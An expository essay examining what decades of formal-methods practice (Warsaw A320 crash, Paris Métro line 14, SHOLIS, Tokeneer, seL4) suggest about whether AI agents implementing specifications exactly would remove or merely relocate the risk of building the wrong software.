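# What decades of formal specification practice predict about spec-driven AI development

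## What a specification says and how it can be wrong

In spec-driven development, a person writes a specification, which states what a program must do but not how, and an AI agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) writes the program from it. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) tried out three tools that carry the label and found the definition still in flux. Every version she came across put the specification before the code, but they differed over what happens to the specification afterward. Some teams drop it once the feature works, others keep it and update it alongside the code, and in the most ambitious version people edit only the specification and never touch the code.

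Specifications vary in strictness. Markdown documents, which are plain text with headings and bullet points, are at the loose end, and tools like Kiro, Spec Kit and OpenSpec work with them. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) gives an example. A developer could tell an agent to add photo sharing to an app and leave it to guess the rest, or could specify that users upload JPEG or PNG files of up to 10 megabytes, that the app stores them under keys starting with the user's ID, that only the uploader can delete a photo, and that the app shrinks each picture to at most 1,024 pixels. Scenarios in a fixed Given/When/Then form are somewhat stricter, because a testing tool can run them against the program. Car makers use stricter specifications still. Their engineers model control algorithms in Simulink, a graphical tool, then generate C code from the model and do not edit the code by hand.

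Logical formulas are at the strict end of the scale. They are formal specifications, written in a mathematical language with exact meaning so that a machine can check claims about them. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) puts ordinary tests on the same scale, at the weak end of what a machine can check, because a test specifies the right answer for one input and no others.

Engineers have written mathematical specifications for industrial systems since the 1980s, a practice known as formal methods. There is therefore a long record of how much effort these specifications took and which mistakes went undetected despite them. That record can help us judge whether an AI agent that always builds exactly what the specification describes would remove the risk of getting the wrong software, or just move that risk from the code into the specification.

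### The world and the machine

"Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, is the source of the usual vocabulary. It distinguished three kinds of statement that people tended to confuse. The definitions here follow the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a list of course definitions taken from the paper. A requirement, R, expresses what the customer wants to be true in the world. A domain assumption, D, describes the world as it is with or without the software. A specification, S, also expresses a wish, but one that a programmer can implement directly and that helps to bring R about.

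R can mention anything at all: burglars, wet runways, what a driver has in mind. S is much more confined. As Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, explains, it can refer only to things that cross the boundary between the machine and the world, because there is no sense in specifying how a program should react to something it cannot detect. That leaves a gap between S and R, and D has to fill it. The whole scheme fits on two lines:

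the program satisfies S

D, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows logically from the left. (Many papers write K, for knowledge, in place of D.) *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) describes the requirements work as complete once engineers have found a suitable D and S, after which implementing S is largely a technical matter. An AI coding agent takes over the implementation. People remain responsible for R and D, which concern the world outside the software. Zave calls that world "the only thing" as far as requirements go.

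Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, applies the scheme to a car with an automatic handbrake. The requirement is that the brake releases when the driver wants to pull away. No sensor can detect what the driver wants, but the controller has a reading of the engine speed, so S requires it to set handBrakeCtrl to "off" when motor.Regime is "up". The requirement then follows from S by substituting equals for equals, provided we assume that motor.Regime is "up" exactly when the engine is speeding up, that setting handBrakeCtrl to "off" releases the brake, that the engine speeds up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator, and that she presses it exactly when she wants to pull away.

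The derivation is valid and the software has no errors, but the car is dangerous. An engine also speeds up when the air conditioning comes on, so on a hot day the brake can release with nobody's foot on the pedal.

### Kinds of specification error

A specification error is a fault in the specification or its assumptions that lets software satisfy the specification and still fail the requirement. The formula is useful because each kind of fault occurs at a particular place in it.

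The requirement itself may be wrong. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person expects [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, and another expects [1, 3, 4], which drops every repeated number. Both readings are sensible, and a typical language model picks the first. If whoever writes the specification chooses the reading the customer did not intend, all the work that follows can match the specification perfectly and still be useless to the customer.

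An assumption may also be false, as with the handbrake. Whether it holds can depend on where people use the software. Easterbrook imagines a door that opens when someone enters a password. It works in an office, where staff remember their passwords and keep them secret. In a care home where residents share passwords because they can't remember them, the same program, built to the same specification, doesn't keep anybody out.

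S may also be too weak, meaning that some programs satisfy S but don't deliver R, even though R is right and D is true. Piskala's photo specification is much better than a bare request for photo sharing, but it defines who may delete a photo without defining who may see one. An agent could show every photo to the whole internet, or to nobody, and still comply with every sentence of the specification.

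A program can also satisfy a formal specification trivially. Many specifications have the form "if the input meets condition A, the output meets condition B". If no input can meet A, the specification is vacuous, and every program satisfies it, including one that does nothing. Similarly, if S contradicts D, the two together imply both R and its opposite, because anything follows from contradictory premises. *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) therefore explicitly requires D and S to be consistent. Such contradictions are easy to miss because a proof checker is correct to accept a derivation from contradictory assumptions.

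A specification that was right can also go out of date. Often the code changes and the document doesn't, which engineers call specification drift. Piskala's remedies are tests that fail when the code no longer matches the specification, or having people edit only the specification and regenerate the code from it. Regenerating keeps the code consistent with S, but if the world or what people want changes, both S and the new code will be out of date. Easterbrook points out that the software itself often causes such changes, because a user who sees an early prototype will think of many things she never asked for.

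### The sorting program that returns nothing

A plausible formal specification for sorting a list of numbers requires the output to be in order: for any two positions i < j in the output, out[i] ≤ out[j].

A program that ignores its input and returns the empty list satisfies the specification. The one-line proof is that an empty list has no two positions, so no pair in it is out of order.

The specification doesn't relate the output to the input, and adding that relation takes more care than you might expect. If we require the output to have the same length as the input, a program can return a list of zeros. If we require it to contain the same values instead, a program can turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3], losing a repeat. Even with both requirements, a program can return [1, 1, 3]. The specification should require the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning that each number occurs exactly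 as many times in the output as in the input. With order and permutation both required, every list has exactly one acceptable output, which for [3, 1, 3] is [1, 3, 3].

Experts can miss this mistake even in a short specification. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a language whose tools check programs against logical conditions. The task was to find the elements that two arrays have in common. The specification's two lines of conditions required everything in the result to appear in both arrays, and the result to contain no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but the empty list satisfies it even when the arrays have elements in common. The specification said "if x is in the result, then x is in both arrays" when it should have said "if and only if". An automated check exposed the error by changing known correct answers into wrong ones and testing whether the specification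 still accepted them.

### The landing at Warsaw

The textbook case of a false assumption is the crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 in Warsaw on 14 September 1993. The plane, with 70 people on board, ran off the end of a runway, hit an embankment and caught fire, and two people died.

Easterbrook and van Lamsweerde both tell a short version. Reverse thrust is dangerous in flight, so the requirement is that it should work only when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The software can't sense this, but it can sense whether the wheels are turning, so the designers assume that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. That assumption fails when the tyres aquaplane, which means they skid on a film of water without turning properly, as can happen on a flooded runway.

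The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) describes the conditions under which the aircraft's ground spoilers and thrust reversers would deploy. The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that rise after touchdown to destroy lift, would extend if either the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms each, or the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers required compression on both legs, whatever the wheel speed. The crew could not override these conditions.

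The design therefore assumed that an aircraft on the runway puts weight on both landing gear legs or, for the spoilers, at least spins up the wheels on both. At Warsaw, that assumption was false for nine seconds.

The tower had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and they came in about 20 knots fast, as their manual allowed. The extra speed is a reserve against a sudden loss of lift. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin notes in his annotated *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* that if the loss never comes, the wings keep lifting and the aircraft floats above the runway. The pilot was also banking to the right against a crosswind. The right leg touched 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, which had their own wheel-speed condition, but they did not respond. At about 1,110 metres the crew had the reverser levers at full, but the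 reversers did not respond either. The left leg registered contact only at 1,525 metres, once the aircraft had slowed enough for its weight to settle on the wheels. The wait was somewhat circular, since the spoilers are the device that takes lift off the wings. They came up fully within two seconds of the left leg's contact, and the reversers reached full power about three seconds after that. By then too little runway remained, and the aircraft crossed the end of it at 72 knots.

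The Main Commission found the aircraft serviceable, and the logic had behaved as its designers intended. The requirement had two parts, that reverse thrust must never engage in the air and that it must be available on the ground. The logic met the first part throughout but failed the second, because it assumed that a landed aircraft compresses both shock absorbers. Aquaplaning made things worse, probably from the start of the rollout, mostly by weakening the brakes once they did work. It may also have kept the wheels below 72 knots, though wheels carrying hardly any weight would struggle to reach that speed on a dry surface too.

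The Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause of the Warsaw crash. They had landed with a tailwind well over the 10-knot limit when they could still have gone around for another attempt. It found that the braking system's design had also affected the crew's actions, as had a manual with too little information on how extra speed lengthens a landing. It recommended that Airbus look into an emergency mode for spoilers and reversers that would bypass the logic.

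In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin rewrote the crew manual's description of the braking systems in a formal notation, which helped him find ambiguities and gaps in it. But the condition on the shock absorbers was already clear enough. A designer needed to know how an A320 sits on its wheels after touching down fast, with one wing low and a tailwind, and rewriting the condition more precisely doesn't provide that information.

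### Checking the program and checking the specification

Verification is checking that a program satisfies its specification, and validation is checking that the specification captures what people want. Easterbrook also counts the step from D and S to R as verification, and he adds that engineers usually do that step by hand, if they do it at all. Checking a program against a precise S is objective, and a machine can do it. Easterbrook considers validation always subjective, because people can disagree about what they need or how the world behaves. Lahiri similarly argues that only the user can finally judge whether an AI-written specification is right.

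Verification methods differ in how much they cover. Tests cover the inputs that somebody thought to try. Model checking automatically explores the states of a model, looking for one that breaks a property. If a sorting routine is restricted to lists of at most five numbers, each between 1 and 5, there are 3,906 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. When something fails, the engineer gets a concrete example of the failure, which is a large part of the method's appeal. But a passing check proves nothing about lists of six numbers, or about the code if the model differs from it.

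A proof can cover lists of every length. It typically shows that some property, called an invariant, holds in every state the program can reach, and a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle can check each step. However, a failed attempt at a proof doesn't show whether the program is wrong or the person or AI writing the proof needs a better idea. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, the program that returns the empty list passes all 3,906 cases and can also be proved to meet it for every length.

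Specifications also differ in coverage. Requiring the output to be in order and a permutation of the input fully specifies what a sorting routine computes, because it determines the output for every input, though it leaves speed open. A partial specification fixes some properties, such as "never crashes", and leaves the rest open. This can be enough for some purposes. "The output is in order" is a good check to run on a sorting routine that somebody wrote with the whole job in mind, but a poor choice as the only instruction for writing one. A human programmer would probably fill the gap using common sense and a conversation with the customer. Lahiri argues that an AI model fills it using patterns in its training data, which will often be fine but carry no information about this particular user.

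Even a complete proof assumes that its trusted base is correct. This base consists of the specification, the checking tools, the hardware model, and any unverified code. Errors in the specification are more likely to go unnoticed than errors in the tools, because thousands of unrelated proofs use the same proof checker, while most specifications are new and tested only by their own project.

### What it means for the risk to shift

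People who say that the risk shifts to the specification may mean either of two things. They may mean relocation, in which about as many misunderstandings occur as before, but they end up in specifications instead of code. Spec-driven development would then change little except who is to blame. Or they may mean concentration, in which precise writing and mechanical checking remove a good share of the errors and the rest sit in a text short enough to read with care. The software would then be better, and reviewers would know where to look for the remaining errors.

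Some early evidence for concentration comes from a small study that Lahiri describes, in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code on benchmark problems. Their rate of correct judgements rose from 40% to 84% when a tool called TiCoder asked them a few well-chosen questions about what the code should do in concrete cases, such as whether the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should be [2, 2]. But experts passed a two-line specification that an empty list satisfies, so a short specification can still be wrong and pass review. Some specifications are also long. For a program like payroll, which consists mostly of rules, S may be nearly as long as the code.

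The answer probably also depends on the kind of error. A reader can find a missing condition in the text by asking how little a program could do and still satisfy the specification, but a false assumption often isn't in the text. Replacing ten thousand lines of code with a one-page specification makes it easier to notice that the page omits who may see the photos, but no easier to notice that air conditioning speeds up an engine.

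The two readings predict different things about software already built to formal specifications. If relocation is right, those systems should have failed their users about as often as ordinary software, with the specification at fault instead of the code. If concentration is right, they should have failed much less often, and the failures should cluster in the assumptions and the unverified parts.

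## Rail, air-traffic and security software specified in logic

To test these predictions, we need to know where serious errors come from when the specification isn't written in logic. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) studied errors that engineers had found on two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo, during integration and system testing, the late stage at which they run the assembled software together. She classed 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

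These errors arose most often because the written requirements didn't match what the spacecraft needed, or because someone had misunderstood how the software fitted in with the rest of the system. Few were slips inside a single module. Requirements errors don't necessarily outnumber coding errors in general, since programmers had probably caught most of their slips in earlier tests. But a programmer who followed every document perfectly would still have produced a large share of the 209 errors.

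Lutz and Mikulski (2004) argued in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers on complicated systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after the system is in use, however carefully they collect them at the start.

### The B method on Paris Métro line 14

The Paris transport operator, RATP, had already used formal methods on SACEM, a signalling system that has controlled train speeds on the RER A commuter line since 1989. Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues (2009) report in *Formal Methods* that validating its 21,000 lines of code took about 100 person-years. An RATP presentation published by Atelier B (2001) adds that engineers found about twenty design and coding errors by rewriting the specification formally, and that the system opened a year late. For line 14, a new driverless line, RATP wanted software that was correct by construction and chose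 the B method.

A developer using B starts with an abstract machine, which consists of some variables, an invariant, and operations that change the variables. A toy railway is enough to show how it works. Let pos(t) be the section of track that train t is in. The invariant is that no two trains share a section:

if t ≠ u, then pos(t) ≠ pos(u)

The operation move(t, s) sends train t into section s, on condition that no train is in s already.

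The B tools turn this into proof obligations, which are statements the developer has to prove before going on. The main one here is that if the invariant holds and the condition is met before a move, the invariant holds afterward. The proof is short. The move changes only pos(t), to s, and no other train was in s, so t shares its section with no other train. If the developer had forgotten the condition, the obligation could not be proved, because another train might have been in s.

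The next step is refinement, which brings the machine closer to something a computer can run. Suppose the developer adds a true-or-false flag for each section, so that the program can see whether a section is free without checking every train. She also has to state how the flags relate to the original variables:

flag(s) = true exactly when some train t has pos(t) = s

The refined move checks that flag(s) is false, sets it to true, and sets the flag of the section the train has left to false. The tools generate new obligations: the refined operation must keep this relation true, and it may only do things that the abstract operation allowed. A programmer who forgets to clear the old flag can't prove the first of these. (Her railway would never have a collision, but it would gradually run out of track.)

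Refinement can also settle choices. If the abstract machine allows any speed below a limit, the refined one may set a particular speed, but that speed must still be below the limit. The developer repeats the process until the last version uses only assignments, conditions and loops of the kind found in ordinary programming languages. A translator then turns that version into code, which for line 14 was Ada.

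Woodcock and colleagues give the sizes for line 14 and for a later driverless shuttle at Roissy airport.

| | Line 14 (1998) | Roissy shuttle (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proofs | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Proofs that needed a person's help | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Work on those proofs, in person-months | 7.1 | 4.6 |

On line 14, people therefore had to guide about 2,250 proofs, or roughly 15 per working day, and software found the rest. The 115,000 lines of B include every level of refinement, so the abstract machines at the top were shorter, but still much longer than a page. B covered the safety-critical third of the software, which starts and stops the trains and opens the doors on trains and platforms.

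The builders skipped unit tests, which check each piece of code by itself, and Woodcock and colleagues say this cut the overall cost significantly. Tests of the whole system all succeeded. Patrick Behm and colleagues, who worked on the project, reported in 1999 that nobody had found a bug in the B software after the team finished the proofs, either in testing or in the first months of service.

### Checking the top-level specification

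Refinement left the builders of line 14 almost no freedom to depart from the specification, which makes them a good stand-in for an AI agent that does exactly what it is asked. But refinement only compares each level with the one above it, so it cannot check the abstract machine at the top.

The toy railway's invariant puts each train in exactly one section, but a real train can span two. When the front of a train enters a new section, the toy program marks the old one as free, so a second train may enter it while the back of the first is still there. The proofs are all correct, but they depend on the false domain assumption that a train occupies only one section at a time.

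RATP checked for such errors itself rather than relying on the builders. In *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*, Boulanger and Gallardo describe how RATP's own team for the fixed equipment drew up properties that the software had to respect and lists of tests to run on the finished program. The builders' specification and RATP's properties were separate attempts to describe a safe railway, so a disagreement between them would have exposed a mistake in one or the other, although a mistaken assumption shared by both teams would have gone undetected.

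Other assumptions concerned the track itself. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, by Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, reports work on the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where Siemens had also proved the control software in B. Those proofs assumed about 300 properties of the network's layout, and somebody had to check that the data for the real network satisfied them. Engineers had spent about a month checking and had found faults. The ProB model checker found the same faults in minutes. It could do so because engineers had written down these domain assumptions precisely enough for a machine to test, which the designers of the Airbus in Warsaw never did with theirs.

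Formal specification is probably easier for railways than for most domains. One operator controls the track, the trains and the doors, the trains can't leave the rails, and stopping is nearly always safe. The RATP presentation also limits B to uninterrupted sequential code, excluding real-time behaviour and low-level system software. Line 14 is good evidence that a full chain of proofs can remove coding errors, but weaker evidence that people can write a correct specification for a less orderly domain.

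### CDIS and the doubt about formality

Nobody built a version of line 14's software without B, so it is impossible to tell how much of the result was due to the method and how much to a careful team with a generous budget. CDIS, a system that displayed information to London's air-traffic controllers, allows a partial comparison because Praxis designed some parts with mathematical notations and others informally. Praxis, a British company that specialised in high-integrity software, delivered the system in 1992 with nearly 200,000 lines of code.

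Pfleeger and Hatton (1997), in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*, compared the parts using the project's own fault records. After delivery, users reported fewer than one fault per thousand lines, which was very good for the time. The formally designed code did better than the rest after delivery, but the two kinds of code had shown no clear difference before it. Pfleeger and Hatton found no compelling evidence that formal design alone had produced better code. They thought it more likely that the formal specification had led to simple, easily tested components, which Praxis had then tested thoroughly.

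Even this comparison is shaky, because the engineers chose which parts to treat formally, and those parts may have been easier or harder to get right for other reasons. *Comments on Formal Methods Application*, a published comment on a later experiment, says that the CDIS results are inconclusive and that rigorous evaluations of formal methods are scarce.

### Faults found by phase on SHOLIS

Praxis kept more detailed records on its next large project, SHOLIS, which it began in 1993. SHOLIS tells the crew of a naval ship whether a helicopter can safely take off or land by comparing sensor readings with stored limits for each type of helicopter. The central safety property required SHOLIS to give a warning whenever conditions were outside the limits and to stay silent when they were inside, since a false alarm could keep a helicopter from landing when it needed to.

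The customer's requirements contained more than 4,000 statements in English. Praxis turned them into a specification of about 300 pages in English and Z, a notation based on set theory and logic. The team wrote the code in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada whose tools can check a program against conditions that programmers attach to it. They first proved properties of the Z specification, mostly by hand, and later used the SPARK tools to prove that the safety-critical code satisfied the specification.

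*Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) reports 330 faults over 19 person-years of work. The seminar slide *Fault Breakdown* also gives the shares for each phase.

| Phase | Share of effort (%) | Share of faults (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | 5 | 3.25 |
| Proofs about the Z specification | 2.5 | 16 |
| High-level design | 2 | 1.5 |
| Detailed design and coding, with informal tests | 17 | 26.25 |
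| Unit tests | 25 | 15.75 |
| Integration tests | 1 | 1.25 |
| Proofs about the code | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| System validation | 9.5 | 21.5 |
| Acceptance tests | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Everything else, such as management and training | 32 | 8 |

Proving properties of the specification took less than six person-months and found about a sixth of all the faults. For the same effort, it found about ten times as many faults as unit testing.

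Most of these proofs concerned preconditions. For each operation, a prover worked out the situations in which the specification allowed a result, and checked that these included every situation in which someone might use the operation. King and colleagues sorted 32 of the faults found this way. Eleven were contradictions, usually between an operation's result and an invariant, and in about four of those the invariant was wrong because it ruled out a legitimate situation. Seven were missing cases, such as raising a value already at its upper limit. Four came from forgetting that some steps must happen before others, for example that the crew has to select something before a certain page makes sense.

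In six of the other ten, the specification was consistent but described the wrong behaviour. In the remaining four, it was too loose because it didn't give the new value of some variable, and in Z, a variable doesn't automatically stay the same when the specification leaves it out. The provers noticed these ten, which the mathematics didn't expose, because they had to understand exactly what the specification meant and realised that it wasn't what anyone wanted.

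Two teams had formally reviewed the specification before the proofs began, but they missed many faults. During the proof work, one of those teams went through the specification again to write about 300 pages of test cases, which took a similar amount of effort to the proofs. That team found four faults in the specification, while the provers found 50.

This should worry anyone who hopes that people will catch specification errors by carefully reading a short text. It also raises a problem for automated proof. An AI that proves properties of a specification could find the contradictions and missing cases, probably faster than the Praxis engineers did. But without information about what the customer wants, it has no basis for rejecting a consistent specification of the wrong behaviour. The engineer who would have noticed the error while working through the proof no longer has to do that work.

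Many faults got past the Z proofs. System validation, in which testers run the finished system, found over a fifth of all faults, and these often came from the requirements or from mistakes in translating them into Z. Testing also found errors in two small but critical calculations with fractional numbers, because the proof tools couldn't handle rounding precisely. The code proofs mostly turned up rare conditions that could have caused a crash, but they also revealed one significant bug, a path through the program that broke a safety invariant. A developer then reproduced it at the test installation by pressing a few buttons.

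King and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse how severe the faults were, and that the Z proofs had the advantage of coming first, when there were plenty of faults to find. SHOLIS was a single project, and three of the paper's four authors worked for Praxis. The comparison of 50 faults with four is more convincing than the table, because both groups studied the same document at the same time.

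### Tokeneer and the attempt to break it

In the early 2000s the US National Security Agency (NSA) hired Praxis to rebuild part of Tokeneer, a system that guards the door of a secure room by checking visitors' smartcards and fingerprints. The NSA wanted to know whether high-quality software had to be as expensive as the industry believed. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) reports that the whole project took 260 person-days and produced 9,939 lines of core code, or 38 lines per person-day. Requirements and specification took 22% of the effort, and code and proof took 29%. Independent testers simulated a year of use and found only two failures within the project's scope, both gaps in the user manual.

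The NSA had to check that the Z specification, which was about 100 pages long, described the right system. Ideally, one person would have known both Z and the problem. The NSA instead paired a Z expert with several people who knew how Tokeneer was supposed to work, and they held one session by phone between Maryland and New Mexico. Barnes and colleagues report that this went well, and that a customer can learn to read Z in a few days. Barnes is less optimistic in a later paper, *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods* (2011). She calls Praxis privileged to have had a Z expert as its customer, and thinks it more realistic to treat the specification as an internal document that helps developers ask the customer good questions in ordinary language.

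The developers had reported zero defects. In 2008 the NSA released the whole project to the public, and within about a year outsiders and new tools had found five. The software engineer Diomidis Spinellis wrote in *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* that he was "not impressed". In less than an hour of reading, he found an "and" that should have been an "or" in code that records whether the audit log has failed. In another defect, the program multiplied a number from a configuration file by ten before checking that it wasn't too large, so a bad file could crash the program while the door was open. The proof tools could have caught this, but Praxis had run them with that type of check turned off.

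Barnes considers two of the five defects harmless and three potential security problems. All five were in the code, which Praxis had not proved to satisfy the whole specification. It had proved only that certain crashes couldn't happen and that the code had some of the required security properties. Later reviewers found the most significant errors in Tokeneer's supporting software, which the same engineers had written without formal methods. This comparison is better than most in the field, although the supporting software was less critical and the engineers may have taken less care over it.

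Jim Woodcock, Emine Aydal and Rod Chapman looked for a different kind of error. They wrote a second model of the system from its requirements, independently of the Praxis specification, and used a tool to generate tests from that model, each with one precondition false. They found nine anomalies.

In one case, an employee opens the door with her card and goes in, and the door closes but stays unlocked for some seconds. A new colleague without access then tries his own card. The system refuses him but does not lock the door, and he misses the error message on the screen and walks in. In another, a security officer tries to load new settings from a faulty floppy disk, and the system silently switches to its defaults. The officer checks only the setting he meant to change, which happens to have the right value, and leaves. But the default closing time is an hour later than the old one, so people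 can now get in after hours.

None of the six security properties Praxis had formalised required the person who goes through the door to be the person whose card opened it, so proving all six would not have prevented the first accident. Woodcock, Aydal and Chapman still judged Tokeneer secure, because their scenarios were unlikely and the NSA had assumed that no authorised user would attack the system on purpose. But finding those scenarios took a second, independent reading of the requirements, much as RATP had made a separate list of properties for line 14.

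### Cost, quality and adoption

IBM made the best-known claims about cost. In the 1980s it worked with Oxford University to write Z specifications for parts of CICS, a system that banks and other large companies use to process transactions. IBM said this had saved 9% of the development cost of a 1989 release, and that customers had reported less than half the usual number of errors in the code specified in Z. Finney (1998) examined these claims. She and Norman Fenton had already concluded in 1996, from the public documents, that the project was valuable but that nobody had substantiated the numbers. An outsider can't check the 9% saving without knowing how IBM estimated what the release would have cost otherwise.

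Woodcock and colleagues surveyed the field more broadly, with questionnaires on 62 industrial projects.

| Effect of formal methods | Better (%) | Worse (%) | No effect or no data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 35 | 12 | 53 |
| Cost | 37 | 7 | 56 |
| Quality | 92 | 0 | 8 |

Five times as many projects reported lower costs as reported higher costs, but more than half reported no effect or had no data. Most of the answers came from people who had worked on the projects and whom the researchers could reach through their own contacts. No respondent disagreed that using formal methods had been a success, and none ruled out using similar methods again, which would be unusual in a fair sample of any technology's users. Woodcock and colleagues acknowledge that people who saw no value in formal methods probably didn't respond.

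The lack of controls matters at least as much. One respondent estimated that design took about 10% more effort than usual and presumed that maintenance had become much cheaper, but admitted that this relied on an assumed fault rate for conventional software. Companies that pay for formal specifications also tend to hire experienced engineers and test heavily, so their software would probably be better than average even without the specifications.

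The T800, a chip that the British company Inmos began to develop in 1986, comes closest to a controlled comparison among the projects that Woodcock and colleagues describe. One team developed its floating-point unit, which handles fractional numbers, formally while another did it conventionally, and the formal team finished at least three months sooner. Engineers later found two bugs in the microcode, the chip's built-in instructions, both introduced after the proof. One came from the program that translated the verified version into assembly code, and the other from someone who had optimised the result by hand.

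Cost records from other projects are less encouraging. On the Standard Mail Guard, a US government project whose developers had to log their hours, formal assurance tasks added about 58% to the cost of the security-critical software. Rockwell Collins spent more than 300 hours per instruction when it first verified a processor's microcode, although it cut that almost tenfold in a second project. Part of the expense therefore comes from learning, but the amount of proof also matters. The proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel took far more work than its code, whereas cloud companies later kept costs down by specifying and checking only selected properties.

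Adoption has remained limited. Hall (1990), who worked at Praxis, wrote in *Seven Myths of Formal Methods* that there was little published evidence for either side of the argument. Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) surveyed 130 prominent specialists for *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*. Even among these specialists, about 38% said that people can "probably" or "definitely" design trustworthy systems without formal methods. Some of the disagreement was over what counts as a formal method, because a few respondents included simple compiler checks and others included only full mathematical proof.

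These experts most often chose engineers' lack of training as the obstacle to industrial use. Garavel and colleagues also cite a survey of 31 people in aerospace, who ranked education, tools and the industrial environment as the top obstacles. Barnes considers tools the biggest barrier, because a company that must maintain a system for twenty years can't depend on software that nobody is paid to support.

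An AI that writes formal specifications and finds proofs would greatly reduce the need for trained engineers, and could make projects like SHOLIS affordable for ordinary companies. It would do less for customers who can't read Z. As customers, the NSA had an expert available and RATP had a whole team with its own idea of what a safe railway was. A company that adopts formal specification because AI has made it cheap may have no such expert or team.

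## Fully verified systems and the bugs that remained

Praxis proved only some of what Tokeneer's specification required, so ordinary coding errors could survive in the rest. Several research groups have since proved that an entire program satisfies its entire specification, a property they call functional correctness. If such a program misbehaves despite a sound proof, the cause must be in the specification, an assumption, or code the proof leaves out. Bugs in these programs are therefore fairly good evidence of what would still go wrong if AI agents always built exactly what people specified.

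### From abstract specification to C code in seL4

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible and runs everything else, including device drivers, as ordinary programs. seL4 is a microkernel with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe using the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the C code does what a formal specification requires.

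They described the kernel at three levels, and the scheduler, which decides what the processor works on next, illustrates how they differ. At the top level, the abstract specification, the scheduler can switch to any thread (a running piece of a program) that is ready, or to the idle thread, which does nothing.

The middle level, the executable specification, defines how the kernel chooses the next thread. The kernel keeps a queue of threads for each priority, searches the queues from the highest priority down, and switches to the first thread that can run, or to the idle thread if it finds none. The queues repeat information stored with each thread, so the team had to prove that the two never disagree. Kernel developers wrote this level in Haskell, a programming language close enough to mathematics for a tool to translate it into Isabelle, and tried it out on simulated hardware. They then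 wrote the bottom level, the C code, by hand to make it fast.

Refinement connects the levels, as it did on line 14. The team chose a relation R between the states of a more abstract system and those of a more concrete one, and proved the following for every step the kernel can take:

if R(a, c) holds and the concrete system can go from c to c′,

then the abstract system can go from a to some a′ for which R(a′, c′) holds

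In the toy railway, R was the statement that a flag is true exactly when a train is in that section. The team proved one such theorem between the C code and the executable specification and another between the two specifications. Together they show that the abstract specification allows everything the C code does. The proofs place no limits on what user programs do with the memory they control, so the result holds for malicious programs too.

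The abstract specification always allows a switch to the idle thread, so a kernel that never ran any program would satisfy that part of it, just as an empty list satisfies a sorting specification that only requires the output to be in order. Klein and colleagues left the choice open so that the abstract specification would not depend on any scheduling policy. Their kernel does run programs, because the executable specification requires it. An AI agent given only the abstract specification would not be told to run any.

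### The cost of the proof

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) give a breakdown of the work in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype | 2 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| Abstract specification | 0.3 |
| Setting up the translation of the prototype into Isabelle | 0.2 |
| Proof connecting the two specifications | 8 |
| Proof connecting the C code to the executable specification | 3 |
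| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 |

seL4's abstract specification took four person-months, less than 2% of the total effort. The proofs took 11 person-years, not counting work on the tools. Including libraries and generated parts, the proofs came to 200,000 lines, which Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, compares to a stack of paper half a metre high.

The team spent most of its effort on invariants and proved more than 150 of them. For example, before the kernel reuses a block of memory, nothing in the system may still refer to what was there. Searching all of memory for leftover references would be slow, so seL4 checks a single pointer. This is safe only because of a chain of invariants about how references, objects and permissions relate, and every kernel operation has to preserve all of them.

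An estimating tool predicted that a kernel of this size would take four person-years to develop in the ordinary way. Klein and colleagues expected a second verified kernel to take eight, including the proof, because they could reuse their tools and experience. But three years after the 2014 paper, *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) still put the cost of verified development at about five times that of good ordinary engineering.

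The effort needed to change the kernel varied enormously. Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A new system call that bundled several existing ones took a day to build and less than a week to verify. Adding reply capabilities, single-use permissions that let one program answer another, changed less than 5% of the code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year. The kernel had begun creating and deleting permissions on the fly, which broke invariants throughout the system. If developers edit a specification and have an AI regenerate both the code and the proof, some one-line edits will probably require a great deal of work.

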